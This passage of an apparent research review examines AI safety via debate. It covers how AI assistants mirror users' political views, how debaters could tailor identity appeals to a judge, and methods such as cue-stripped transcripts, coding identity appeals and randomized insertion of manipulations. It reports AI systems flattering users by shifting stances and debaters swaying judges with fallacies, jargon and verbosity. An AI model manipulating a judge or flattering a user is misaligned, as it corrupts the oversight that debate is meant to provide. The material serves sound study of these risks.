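Fu and colleagues' raters judged that commentaries treated one position as the only defensible one 18% of the time when written with no information about the user, 30% with a group profile and 38% with the user's opinion. Fu and colleagues conclude that tailoring to identity is harder to notice than tailoring to opinion, because the text looks more balanced while its stance shifts. A blinded reader in a persona swap could therefore fail to guess the persona even though the debater had used it.

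### Measuring tailoring with a mirroring coefficient

Timoneda adapted the résumé design to ordinary conversation. Scripted users chatted with six AI assistants, revealed their views on a topic, and then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal. They pressed twice for a direct answer. The 7,500 conversations produced 22,500 answers on five topics, plus 5,400 on gun control. Two LLMs scored each answer that took a position from 0 to 10, where 10 on abortion meant legal in all cases. Timoneda then fitted this regression:

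stance = a + b × identity + c × pressure

Identity runs from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal), and pressure is the number of times the user has pressed for an answer. The mirroring coefficient, b, is how far the answer moves towards the user's side with each one-point step in identity. If b is 0.79, a strongly liberal user gets an answer about 3.2 points higher than a strongly conservative one.

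| Assistant, on abortion | Answers that took no position | Mirroring coefficient | Answers in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | 0 |

The coefficient leaves out answers that took no position, which makes it fragile for every assistant except GPT-5.5. Timoneda recalculated it under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers. GPT-5.5's coefficient stayed between 0.32 and 1.08, but Claude's could have been anywhere from −2.55 to 2.59. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in almost none of its replies to anyone else.

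A debater with an assigned side cannot decline to take a position, so most of this problem would disappear. Its stance is also fixed, so researchers would need a different outcome, such as a blinded reader's rating of how strongly each argument appeals to conservative or progressive values. With the judge persona coded from −2 to +2, b would measure how strongly the debater tailors its case to the judge.

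All six assistants agreed with users much more readily about whether pineapple belongs on pizza than about politics. On climate change, most did not change their answers to suit the user, though Grok gave sceptics less evidence-based answers. All six condemned Nazism to every user. Timoneda concludes that the assistants show restraint on politics because of developer policy, not because they lack the ability to adapt. If that is right, an assistant's restraint is poor evidence that a debater would show restraint, because the debater is instructed to win.

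### When tailoring is legitimate

People routinely adjust what they say to their listeners, and a debater that didn't would often be less useful. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, the decisive point is that one traveller has no passport yet. A judge's concerns can be relevant in the same way. Suppose Paul, the right-leaning judge, says he worries that police take too long to respond to burglaries. A debater that explains how clinicians would free officers for those calls gives him a reason connected to the policy's effects, which its opponent can challenge. Telling him that conservatives across the country support the plan gives him no such reason.

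It is harder to judge a debater that reads only that Paul is a Republican and guesses that he worries about burglaries, because the guess may be right about Republicans on average but wrong about Paul. Researchers can test whether a debater is responding to the person or the label by crossing party labels with personal views, as Fu and colleagues did. For example, they could write four personas, with one Republican and one Democrat who worry about burglaries, and one of each who worry about people getting hurt during police calls. If the arguments follow the worry regardless of party, the debater is answering the judge's concerns. If they follow the party even when it conflicts with the worry, the debater is relying on a stereotype, as Kimi-K2.5 appeared to do with its left-leaning conservative.

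Tailored arguments also need to be consistent with each other. A debater could tell left-leaning judges that the plan will shrink the police force and tell right-leaning judges that no officer will lose a job. Neither transcript would look wrong by itself, but a researcher who compared the two would see the contradiction.

Omissions are harder to assess. A debater may tell one group that fewer people will get hurt and the other that patrols will increase. Both statements may be true, and in principle the opponent can fill in what is missing. But the opponent is trying to persuade the same judge, so it also has an incentive to skip considerations that the judge's group usually dismisses. Both debaters could then argue honestly without ever giving the judge a reason to reconsider what matters.

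Hiding the judge's description from the debaters would not entirely prevent this. In Timoneda's experiment, every assistant could correctly order users on an ideological scale from a few conversational remarks, on the topics where users' views ranged across five levels. A judge who questions the debaters may reveal just as much.

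## Removing political cues from the transcript and judging it again

Political loyalty can affect a verdict only if the judge can tell which answer belongs to which camp. Judges can often tell from the wording of the debate, because a debater names a party, uses one camp's vocabulary or quotes one camp's think tank. A cue-stripped transcript is a copy of the debate without these cues. If left-leaning and right-leaning judges disagree less on this copy than on the original, the cues probably caused part of their disagreement.

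### How to strip a transcript

In the invented debate over sending clinicians to emergency calls, a researcher might make these changes:

| Kind of cue | Original transcript | Cue-stripped transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Party name | "Democratic mayors have already tried this." | "Mayors of several cities have already tried this." |
| Group label | "Conservatives should welcome the savings." | "Anyone who wants lower spending should welcome the savings." |
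| Loaded term | "This is a step towards defunding the police." | "This is a step towards a smaller police budget." |
| Partisan source | "A conservative think tank puts the cost at $4 million." | "A research institute puts the cost at $4 million." |

The test has four steps:

1. List every cue in the statements of both debaters.
2. Rewrite the transcript, replacing each cue with neutral wording and leaving the rest alone.
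3. Ask raters who don't know which version is which to check that every claim, reason and piece of evidence appears in both. Ask other raters, who see only the rewritten version, to guess each debater's politics. If they do little better than chance, few cues remain.
4. Show each version to new judges from both political groups, chosen at random. Judges who have already given a verdict on the debate may simply repeat it.

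Rewriting the transcript can itself change verdicts. An LLM told to remove party names will probably also shorten some sentences, smooth out others and drop an occasional example. Researchers therefore need a control in which the same LLM rewords the transcript just as heavily but keeps every political cue.

| Version (invented data) | Left-leaning judges picking A | Right-leaning judges picking A | Partisan gap |
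|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Control rewrite | 69% | 41% | 28 points |
| Cue-stripped transcript | 64% | 46% | 18 points |

The gap on the cue-stripped transcript is 12 points smaller than on the original, but rewording alone accounts for 2 of those points. The researcher credits the cues with the other 10, the difference between 28 and 18. (With 200 judges from each side reading each version, a fall of 10 points could still be chance.)

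A smaller gap doesn't always mean that judges paid more attention to the arguments. Suppose the rewrite was so vague that a little over a third of the judges in each group couldn't follow the debate and guessed. Their guesses would split evenly, so support for A would fall from 69% to about 62% on the left and rise from 41% to about 44% on the right, which is also a gap of 18 points. Asking judges to state each debater's main argument would help to distinguish guessing from closer attention, since judges who guessed would do badly.

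### Speakers with different politics and the same position

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily four LLMs from the Qwen and Llama families accepted a speaker's arguments. It kept the defended position the same and varied the speaker's politics.

The researchers first rebuilt 5,376 debates on politics and economics from Durmus and Cardie's Debate.org collection. In each debate, an LLM gave its own view on the question and then replied to one debater's messages in turn. Other LLMs labelled each reply by whether it challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the debater's argument, and the researchers counted accepting or amplifying an argument as adopting it. By the fifth message, the models adopted the arguments of left-wing debaters 39.0% of the time and those of right-wing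 debaters 15.5% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the debater's apparent expertise, rhetorical style and distance from the model's starting view, the left-wing advantage was 7.6 points.

Some messages had to be reworded to address the LLM instead of the original opponent, which gives a rough idea of how well a rewrite preserves an argument. Human annotators compared 100 reworded messages with the originals and judged that 93% kept the stance, argument and supporting information. If errors occurred at random in 7% of statements, about a third of six-statement debates would contain at least one altered argument.

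People on Debate.org chose their own topics and sides, so a left-wing debater usually defended a left-wing position. To separate a speaker's politics from the position they defended, Elbouanani and colleagues generated speakers for the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. For each statement, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three arguments in favour and three against from each of five outlooks, from radical left to radical right. Another LLM then played the speaker, using only the arguments it received. A left-wing speaker might therefore defend a conservative position, and a right-wing speaker a progressive one. This part of the study covered 89,280 conversations.

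The position mattered most, with the models 29.4 points more likely to adopt an argument for a progressive position than one for a conservative position. With the position held fixed, they were still 13.6 points more likely to adopt a left-wing speaker's argument than a right-wing speaker's (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 15.7). The advantage over radical right speakers was 27.5 points. When speakers chose their own side, the left–right difference was 36.5 points, so much of that difference probably came from the positions left-wing speakers defended.

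An LLM talking to one person may just be agreeable, so Elbouanani and colleagues also put both debaters into the same conversation, which is closer to AI debate with an LLM judge. In the rebuilt Debate.org debates, the model preferred the left-wing participant in 61.3% of comparisons and the right-wing one in 32.7%. Left-wing participants mostly argued for left-wing positions, so these figures don't separate a preference for the speaker from a preference for the position. They do show that the model still leaned left when the other side could respond.

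The model's favourite had also won the original human vote in 56.9% of 4,149 cases, only modestly better than chance. The human votes are not a reliable measure of who debated better, because those voters mostly favoured the debater who shared their ideology. But the low agreement shows that LLM judges would be poor substitutes for those voters, regardless of which judged better.

### Changing the text a judge learned from

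Elbouanani and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) two of the models on political articles. They trained one copy of each model on Wikipedia articles and another on articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with its Grok models. The two sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects.

| Model | Left-wing advantage before fine-tuning | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
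|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 points | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 points | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

The paper calls the smaller model's result a reversal, and in the raw adoption rates Grokipedia training did move the model towards right-wing and especially radical right speakers. But the adjusted figure of −1.2 has a confidence interval from −3.5 to 1.0, so the data show that the left-wing advantage disappeared, but not that a right-wing advantage replaced it. The 14.4-point difference between the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions is much larger than chance would explain.

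For AI debate, this means that an LLM judge's response to political cues can change with its training data, so a developer would have to measure the effect of cues again after updating the model. The experiment does not show that a judge without a left–right difference is fair, because a model could eliminate the difference by undervaluing good left-wing arguments as easily as by correcting a bias against right-wing ones.

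### Speakers who also gave different reasons

The 13.6 points do not measure the effect of the speaker's identity alone, because speakers with different politics defended the same position for different reasons. In one example from Elbouanani and colleagues, a left-wing speaker opposes a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing speaker opposes it because the state is overreaching. A model that accepts the first argument and rejects the second might be reacting to a political signal, or it might find one reason better. The instructions for radical right speakers included ethnonationalist and anti-egalitarian reasoning, which a model could reject on its merits.

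The annotators checked that the generated arguments were of comparable quality, but comparable quality is difficult to guarantee. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* found that more liberal people tended to write more persuasive arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned a similar difference from human text, which would give left-wing speakers an advantage in content.

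The speakers' arguments also revealed their politics, even though the writing prompt banned any mention of the assigned outlook. Five annotators who could not see the assignments identified the right one of the five outlooks in 92% of 100 arguments. Judges could likewise be fairly sure of each debater's politics after reading a transcript stripped of party names and loaded terms. If the reasons themselves reveal a debater's politics, a researcher cannot remove that cue without also removing the argument.

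### Party labels in experiments on people

Changing only the party behind a policy, while keeping its wording the same, isolates the cue more cleanly. The experiments in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) used two invented welfare programmes. The generous one paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with medical insurance, food stamps and a job guarantee. The harsh one paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with only partial insurance.

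In the first experiment, liberal and conservative students liked a programme better when they thought their own party supported it. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals averaged 5.46 with Democratic support and 3.15 with Republican support, while conservatives averaged 2.69 and 5.49 respectively. Whether the programme was generous or harsh had no detectable effect on which group liked it more.

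The second experiment included a version without any party information, so it works as a cue-stripping test. The participants were 54 liberal students.

| What liberal students read | Generous programme | Harsh programme |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Policy and party support | 3.20 (Republicans support it) | 5.00 (Democrats support it) |

The students preferred the programme that suited their values when they saw no party cue, but the programme their party supported when they saw one. Cohen found the same reversal among conservatives who read about both programmes side by side. Those who saw the party information reported reading just as closely, and remembered as many details, as those who did not.

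The party information in these experiments came with quotations from politicians, so the students might have been responding to the politicians' arguments instead of the party label. Cohen checked this with 29 liberals, giving some of them only the percentages of each party that supported the generous programme. Learning that Democrats opposed it lowered average support from 5.20 to 4.07, so the party label affected support even without the quotations. The samples were small, and Cohen selected students with strong views, which probably made the effects larger than they would be among ordinary judges.

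Later experiments have repeatedly found that party cues move opinions, though often by less than Cohen found. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt asked 854 Americans about five policies, with or without stating Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's positions. The cues moved people towards their own side's leader by about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with about one and a half points in Cohen's second experiment. The effect may be smaller for a typical policy, because the researchers picked issues on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects.

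These experiments show that cues move opinions, but not that people stop listening to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested both on 24 policy issues. In an article for MIT, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Tappin and Rand explain that more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden saw one of the following before giving an opinion:

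- their leader's position,
- a message arguing against that position,
- both, or
- neither.

The leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments moved people by a similar amount whether or not they also saw that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and found that the results held.

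This seems to conflict with earlier work. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found in experiments on immigration and energy that when politicians were polarised, people relied more on party endorsements and less on substantive arguments. The 2023 study covers many more issues, which is a reason to give it more weight, but its cues only stated a leader's position, without the usual talking points. AI debaters would mix cues with arguments, as politicians do.

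If political cues and arguments affect verdicts separately, removing the cues would make judges favour their own side less without making them more responsive to reasons. In the regression with strong and weak arguments, the gap between left and right would then be smaller, and the effect of argument quality would be unchanged.

Debates may also weaken cues by supplying information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. The reduction is not guaranteed, since Cohen's students also had detailed information and still followed their party. The experiments suggest that telling judges to concentrate would be a poor replacement for removing the cues.

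### Topics that reveal the party

The question itself contains political cues. Most Americans who follow politics could guess which party is more likely to support sending clinicians instead of police, so judges who read the edited transcript may still vote for their side. The remaining 18-point gap therefore isn't a measure of sincere disagreement, and the 10 points credited to the removed cues are only the part of political loyalty that depended on the wording.

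*A political spectrograph*, a survey study, shows that readers can infer a lot about a statement's politics from its content. Readers placed political statements on the ideological spectrum, and it made little difference whether a statement appeared alone or after an introduction such as "A Democrat says".

Cohen expected party cues to matter most when a policy is ambiguous, and least on subjects such as abortion, where people have already settled on the moral meaning. Removing the cues should therefore be most informative for unfamiliar policies. On a familiar policy, judges already know which side is theirs, so removing the party names might change nothing even if every verdict were based on political identity.

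LLM judges can detect politics in text that looks neutral. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to name the party of members of the US Congress from single tweets. It was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the same tweets. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe would tell which was which about 94% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets contain no political signal, but Tam concludes that the model holds more partisan information than its answers show. An LLM judge's failure to name the debaters' parties would therefore be weak evidence that the transcript was free of political cues.

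Researchers could try to remove the political signal from inside the model instead of from the text. Tam did this by deleting the component of the activations that separated the two parties, then asked the model to complete political sentences. The model completed a sentence about Bernie Sanders with a neutral biography, but it still ended one about Medicare for All with a conservative criticism. Tam says the method weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality. The experiment tested the text the model wrote, so the method's effect on verdicts is unknown.

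### Sources that carry information

Removing a source's name also removes evidence about whether to believe it. Arceneaux et al. (2025) point out in *Popularity or Partisanship* that people on social media have to identify credible sources, whatever their politics, while sorting through partisan, quality and popularity cues. A think tank's name, for example, can be several of these cues at once.

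Removing a source's name can greatly change how much weight a fair-minded judge gives the evidence. Suppose Nora and Paul both know that the researchers behind debater A's trial are right 75% of the time. They give the trial a likelihood ratio of 3 and conclude that clinicians probably reduce injuries. If the rewrite replaces the researchers' name with "a research group", and the judges think that group is equally likely to be right 75% or 55% of the time, they expect it to be right 65% of the time on average. The likelihood ratio then falls to 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9.

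| Judge (invented data) | Before | With the source named | With the source removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 67% | 86% | 79% |
| Paul | 33% | 60% | 48% |

If each judge votes for A when the claim seems more likely true than false, the judges agree when the source is named and disagree when it isn't. Removing the source therefore creates a partisan gap between two people who weighed the evidence fairly. It would also help a debater who relied on an unreliable source, because the ratio for that source's report would rise from 1.2 to 1.9.

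Party labels can carry this kind of information too. In Cohen's first experiment, students of both political groups rated a programme more favourably when its supporters seemed to go against their usual ideology. *Can Leaders Persuade* compared immigration speeches by Obama and Trump with the same messages recorded by an actor, and also found that leaders persuaded people when they said something unexpected. A Republican who backs clinicians may know something about the plan that overcame an initial dislike of it. A judge can take account of that only if the transcript includes the speaker's party.

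A compromise is to replace a partisan name with a description that keeps the evidence of reliability, such as "a randomised trial in a city of similar size" or "a group whose last four forecasts were accurate". *Endorsements vs. information* offers some support for this from COVID-19 messages. Partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, whereas expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised it and rarely divided people by party. But a rewriter who trusts one side's institutions more could describe them more generously, so raters from both political groups should check the descriptions of sources as well as the arguments.

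## Counting identity appeals and how often they win

Researchers can use content analysis to measure how often debaters appeal to the judge's political group and whether those appeals win verdicts. People or LLMs follow written rules to label every turn in a collection of debates, and the researchers then compare how often debaters win with and without these appeals. Comparing a transcript with its cue-stripped copy can't answer either question, because it shows only the combined effect of all the political cues.

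### What counts as an identity appeal

An identity appeal offers membership of a political group as a reason to accept or reject an answer. In the debate over sending clinicians to emergency calls, these invented sentences would count:

- "Progressives have fought for this plan for years, so don't desert them now."
- "Only people who hate the police would support an idea like this."
- "Look at who opposes the plan, and you'll know which side you belong on."

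An appeal to a value gives a reason that doesn't depend on who else accepts it, such as "A person in distress needs care before anything else" or "The city shouldn't spend money it doesn't have". Either reason may please one political camp more than the other, but any judge could accept it and the opponent can dispute it.

A coder can delete the group from the sentence and see whether a reason remains. "Conservatives should welcome the savings" still mentions the savings, so a coder would mark it as both an identity appeal and a value appeal. The third example above gives no reason once the group is deleted, so it would be marked only as an identity appeal.

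Some sentences mention a group without appealing to identity. "The plan would cut forty police jobs" describes an effect on a group. "A Republican mayor who opposed the plan now backs it" may be useful evidence about the plan. Researchers need to decide how to label such sentences in their written rules, called a codebook, before anyone starts labelling.

A codebook should also separate praise for the judge's side from attacks on the other side. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, and smaller models trained on its labels, to code more than 400,000 American news episodes. Fox News reinforced Republican viewpoints in 69.8% of its segments and criticised Democratic ones in 61.6%. MSNBC reinforced Democratic viewpoints in 39.3% of its segments and criticised Republican ones in 52.5%. Counting only attacks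 would put the two stations about 9 points apart, and counting only support would put them about 30 points apart.

### Agreement between coders

Two coders label each turn separately, without knowing the verdict, since a coder who knows that a debater won may read its statements more kindly. Researchers then measure how well the coders agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

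Here p_o is the share of turns on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| 100 turns (invented data) | Coder 2: appeal | Coder 2: no appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: appeal | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder 1: no appeal | 8 | 72 | 80 |
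| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The coders agree on 84 of the 100 turns, so p_o is 0.84. By chance they would both say "appeal" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of turns and both say "no appeal" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. Kappa is less misleading than the 84% figure because the coders agreed on only 12 of the 28 turns that at least one of them marked as an appeal.

Raw agreement is most misleading when a label is rare. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled the explanations that people wrote after judging AI debates. They agreed on 80% of explanations when coding whether the judge had mentioned a bias or a flaw in the reasoning. But about 86% of explanations mentioned neither, according to the final tally. If both researchers had used the labels in those proportions, they would have agreed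 on about 75% by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.2. They later settled their disagreements in a meeting, but this does not show that another pair would choose the same labels.

### LLM coders and their political lean

LLMs can label far more transcripts than people can. Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three trained research assistants to rate 250 news segments from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The average was 0.87 between GPT-4o and the assistants and 0.88 among the assistants.

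Dutta and colleagues also found that eight rhetorical features explained 73% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings. These included support for each party's viewpoints, blame directed at each party, and inflammatory language. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers took the features from GPT-4o's own explanations of its ratings. Support for a party's viewpoints is also almost the same thing as partisanship. A debater assigned to a conservative answer will support a conservative viewpoint in nearly every turn, so researchers could not use this feature to identify identity appeals.

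Coders can agree with each other and still share a political lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three LLMs (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to score the political values in other models' answers, and kappa between them ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The three gave almost identical scores to an answer written to be balanced, placing it 15.5 points to the left on average, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). This was a single answer, and it may really have leaned slightly left. Kappa measures only agreement, so it could not have shown whether the coders shared a lean.

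A left-leaning coder might label "working families deserve better" as an appeal to a value and "hard-working taxpayers deserve better" as an appeal to identity. Researchers can test for this bias by swapping the political groups in a sample of turns and checking whether the coder gives the same labels. They can also use several LLMs. Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models, which differed in political orientation, and the main contrasts between stations remained. Human coders need the same checks, and ideally they should come from both the left and the right.

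### The strategies debaters used on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each rate how heavily the debaters and consultants in their COVID-19 study relied on 11 persuasion strategies, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extensively). The table shows how often both LLMs detected the five most relevant strategies.

| Strategy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting conflicting evidence | 67% | 43–56% |
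| Encouraging critical thinking | 25–28% | 15–23% |
| Offering alternative explanations | 23–27% | 25–35% |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 7–8% | 0–3% |
| Describing harms | 3–5% | 3–10% |

The models rarely tried to build rapport, encourage empathy, address psychological needs or tell stories. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on direct, logical persuasion than on emotional appeals.

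This does not show that the debaters avoided identity appeals, because none of the 11 categories covers them. The categories come from a study in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The nearest one, "Common Ground/Shared Reality", covers beliefs or values that the speaker shares with the listener. A coder might put "Progressives have fought for this plan for years" there, under rapport, or in no category.

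The two LLMs' ratings were also only moderately correlated, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.68. Correlation is a weaker test of agreement than kappa, because if one coder always rated exactly one point higher than the other, their ratings would correlate perfectly but never match.

These debaters also had not been trained to win. They were following instructions to argue from evidence, so the lack of emotional appeals may mostly reflect those instructions. Training can change how a debater argues, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, where the critic began writing at length. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the count at several points during training to see whether identity appeals become more common.

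### Why a raw win rate misleads

Even with reliable labels, a lower win rate for debaters who make identity appeals would not show that the appeals fail, because debaters choose when to use them. In the COVID-19 consultancies, consultants arguing for the wrong answer encouraged critical thinking in 20–23% of cases, compared with 15% for those arguing for the right one. If debaters likewise turn to identity appeals when their evidence is weak, the appeals will appear more often in debates those debaters were already likely to lose.

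In 400 invented debates, debater A has strong evidence in half and weak evidence in the other half. An identity appeal raises A's chance of winning from 70% to 80% with strong evidence and from 30% to 40% with weak evidence. A makes an appeal in 40 of the 200 debates with strong evidence and 160 of the 200 with weak evidence.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose appeals have no effect, but A has information about each judge's politics. A wins 70% of verdicts from 200 judges who already favour its answer and 30% from 200 who don't. It makes an appeal to 160 judges in the first group and 40 in the second.

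| When A makes appeals (invented data) | Wins with an appeal | Wins without | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when its evidence is weak | 96 of 200 (48%) | 124 of 200 (62%) | −14 points | +10 points |
| Mostly to judges already on its side | 124 of 200 (62%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | +24 points | 0 points |

A researcher could compare only debates with equally strong evidence and similar judges. But that requires ratings of the evidence, which may be partisan. Debaters may also respond to things no one recorded, such as a judge's irritated question.

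### Inserting appeals at random

Researchers avoid both errors by choosing at random which debates contain an appeal. They take a finished transcript and write several versions that differ by one sentence in A's second turn.

| Version | Sentence added to A's turn (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "The council expects to vote on the plan before the end of the year." |
| Value appeal | "A person in distress needs care before anything else." |
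| Identity appeal | "Progressives have fought for this plan for years, so don't desert them now." |

They write matching versions for debater B and give each judge one version at random. The neutral sentence controls for the effect of a longer turn. If left-leaning judges pick A more often after the identity appeal than after the neutral sentence, identity drove some of their verdicts. The value appeal serves as a comparison because a judge may properly be swayed by a value they had overlooked.

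Liu and colleagues ran a randomised test of this type on rhetorical tricks that had nothing to do with politics. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had LLMs argue for the guilt of two suspects, only one of whom was the culprit. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of these techniques:

- Anchoring, which keeps returning to the opening facts as a frame for everything that follows.
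- Verbosity, which adds words and supporting detail to make the same case.
- Jargon, which uses legal or technical language to sound authoritative.
- Fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim or presenting only two options.

Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, because the researchers applied each technique to either side and wrote two variants each time. That gives 4 × 17 = 68 debates. Each of 369 judges read one debate and chose a culprit, with a $0.50 bonus for being right. The researchers then fitted this regression:

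log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

As before, p is the probability that a judge picks A. X is +1 if A's arguments were manipulated, −1 if B's were, and 0 if neither's were. They estimated that a judge picks A 69.3% of the time when A is manipulated and 52.0% when B is. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Debates | Judges | Picked A | Regression estimate |
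|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| A manipulated | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| B manipulated | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The observed percentages show a less tidy pattern than the regression. Judges picked A slightly less often when A was manipulated than when neither side was, so the manipulations helped B but did not visibly help A. Only 72 judges saw the unaltered debates, so their rate of picking A could easily be 10 points off, and the manipulations could still have helped both sides equally. The 17-point gap between the two manipulated conditions is much firmer evidence that style affected verdicts.

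No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 judges saw each technique. The researchers also found no sign that the four effects differed. A similar study of identity appeals should therefore assign its judges to only one or two kinds of appeal.

The 8.6-point effect is also probably larger than the effect jargon or verbosity would have in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues selected debates that swayed LLM judges. Before recruiting people, they had six LLMs judge each altered debate and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the rest until they passed. Training also keeps whatever sways the judge, so the figure may be more relevant to debaters that have trained against LLM judges.

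The researchers also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the manipulation. In a live debate about clinicians, B could reply that A had named a political group instead of giving a reason. Future tests could include a version with that reply to see whether it cancels the effect.

Speaking order also needs balancing. A always spoke first, and judges picked A about 60% of the time both in the two stories where A's suspect was guilty and in the two where the suspect was innocent. With only four stories, A may have had the better case in each, but going first could matter as much as any of the techniques.

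The judges came from 35 countries, and only 35 of the 400 people who completed the study lived in the United States. Even a political version of the study could not have tested American party loyalty with this sample.

### Mild and hostile arguments

An identity appeal that attacks the other side may win over one group of judges and harden another's opposition. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) tested how people respond to arguments against positions they care about deeply. (This is Patrick Liu, not the Liu of the detective study.) Participants named a political issue and their position on it, and a version of GPT-3 wrote arguments tailored to their answers. In *The Fairest Test*, a plain-language account of the work, Velez explains that he wanted to test the theory of motivated reasoning under the conditions most favorable to it, because its defenders could say that earlier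 experiments had used issues people did not care enough about.

In the first experiment, 1,782 people read short arguments for their position, against it, or both. Critical responses rose from about 9% among people who read only supporting arguments to 25% among those who read only opposing ones. People's positions hardly changed, but their average certainty started at 97 out of 100, which left little room for an increase. The last two experiments therefore used new scales for how extreme people's positions were and how strongly they defended them. Those experiments also made the arguments hostile.

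| Arguments against the person's position | Strength or extremity | Certainty or defence |
|---|---|---|
| Short and neutral (experiment 1) | No change | No change |
| Short and neutral (experiment 2) | No change | Fell |
| A paragraph disagreeing (experiment 3) | Fell | No change |
| A milder paragraph (experiment 5) | No change | Fell |
| A hostile paragraph (experiment 5) | Rose | No change |
| A hostile paragraph (experiment 4) | Rose | Rose |

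Hostile arguments made people's positions more extreme in both experiments that used them, while milder arguments either softened positions or left them unchanged. *The Fairest Test* describes milder arguments as lowering both certainty and strength, but no single experiment found both effects. Only one of the two experiments with hostile arguments found that they made people defend their positions more strongly.

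Velez and Liu attacked people's positions on issues rather than their political groups, and no opponent replied, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence about identity appeals in AI debate. The experiments still suggest that researchers should test praise for the judge's side separately from attacks on the other side.

A debater might also widen the partisan gap between judges without insulting anyone, just by reminding them that the two camps are in conflict. In *Us vs Them* (2026), Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini ran an online experiment with a representative American sample of 12,960 people. Drawing attention to an economic or cultural conflict, without giving any news about it, increased disagreement on a range of political issues by 8–35%.

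An overall win rate can hide the effect of identity appeals. Suppose an appeal raises A's support by 8 points among left-leaning judges and lowers it by 8 points among right-leaning judges. On a balanced panel, A wins as often as before, but the partisan gap has grown by 16 points.

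## What judges say decided their verdict

A judge's explanation might show whether an identity appeal, a piece of evidence or something else decided the verdict. Explanations are easy to collect and read, but psychologists have found that people can be sincerely wrong about why they made a choice.

### Collecting and coding justifications

Researchers can ask each judge to write, straight after the verdict, what decided it. An open question works better than a checklist, because a list that puts "the evidence" next to "my political side" makes it obvious which answer sounds respectable. Questions about bias should come last so that they don't influence the verdict or the explanation. Two coders who don't know the judge's politics then label each justification by the kind of reason it gives:

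- Evidence: a fact, a study, or a failure to answer one.
- Values: how much an outcome matters.
- Source: how far to trust whoever supplied a claim.
- Group: who supports or opposes the answer.

A justification can have more than one label. The three justifications below are invented, written as if by judges of the debate over whether to send clinicians or police to mental-health emergencies.

| Justification (invented) | Verdict | Codes |
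|---|---|---|
| "Injuries fell in the other city and B had no reply. Nobody should get hurt for being ill." | A | Evidence, values |
| "That institute got the last two city budgets wrong, so I ignored its figures." | B | Source |
| "The anti-police crowd has wanted this for years." | B | Group |

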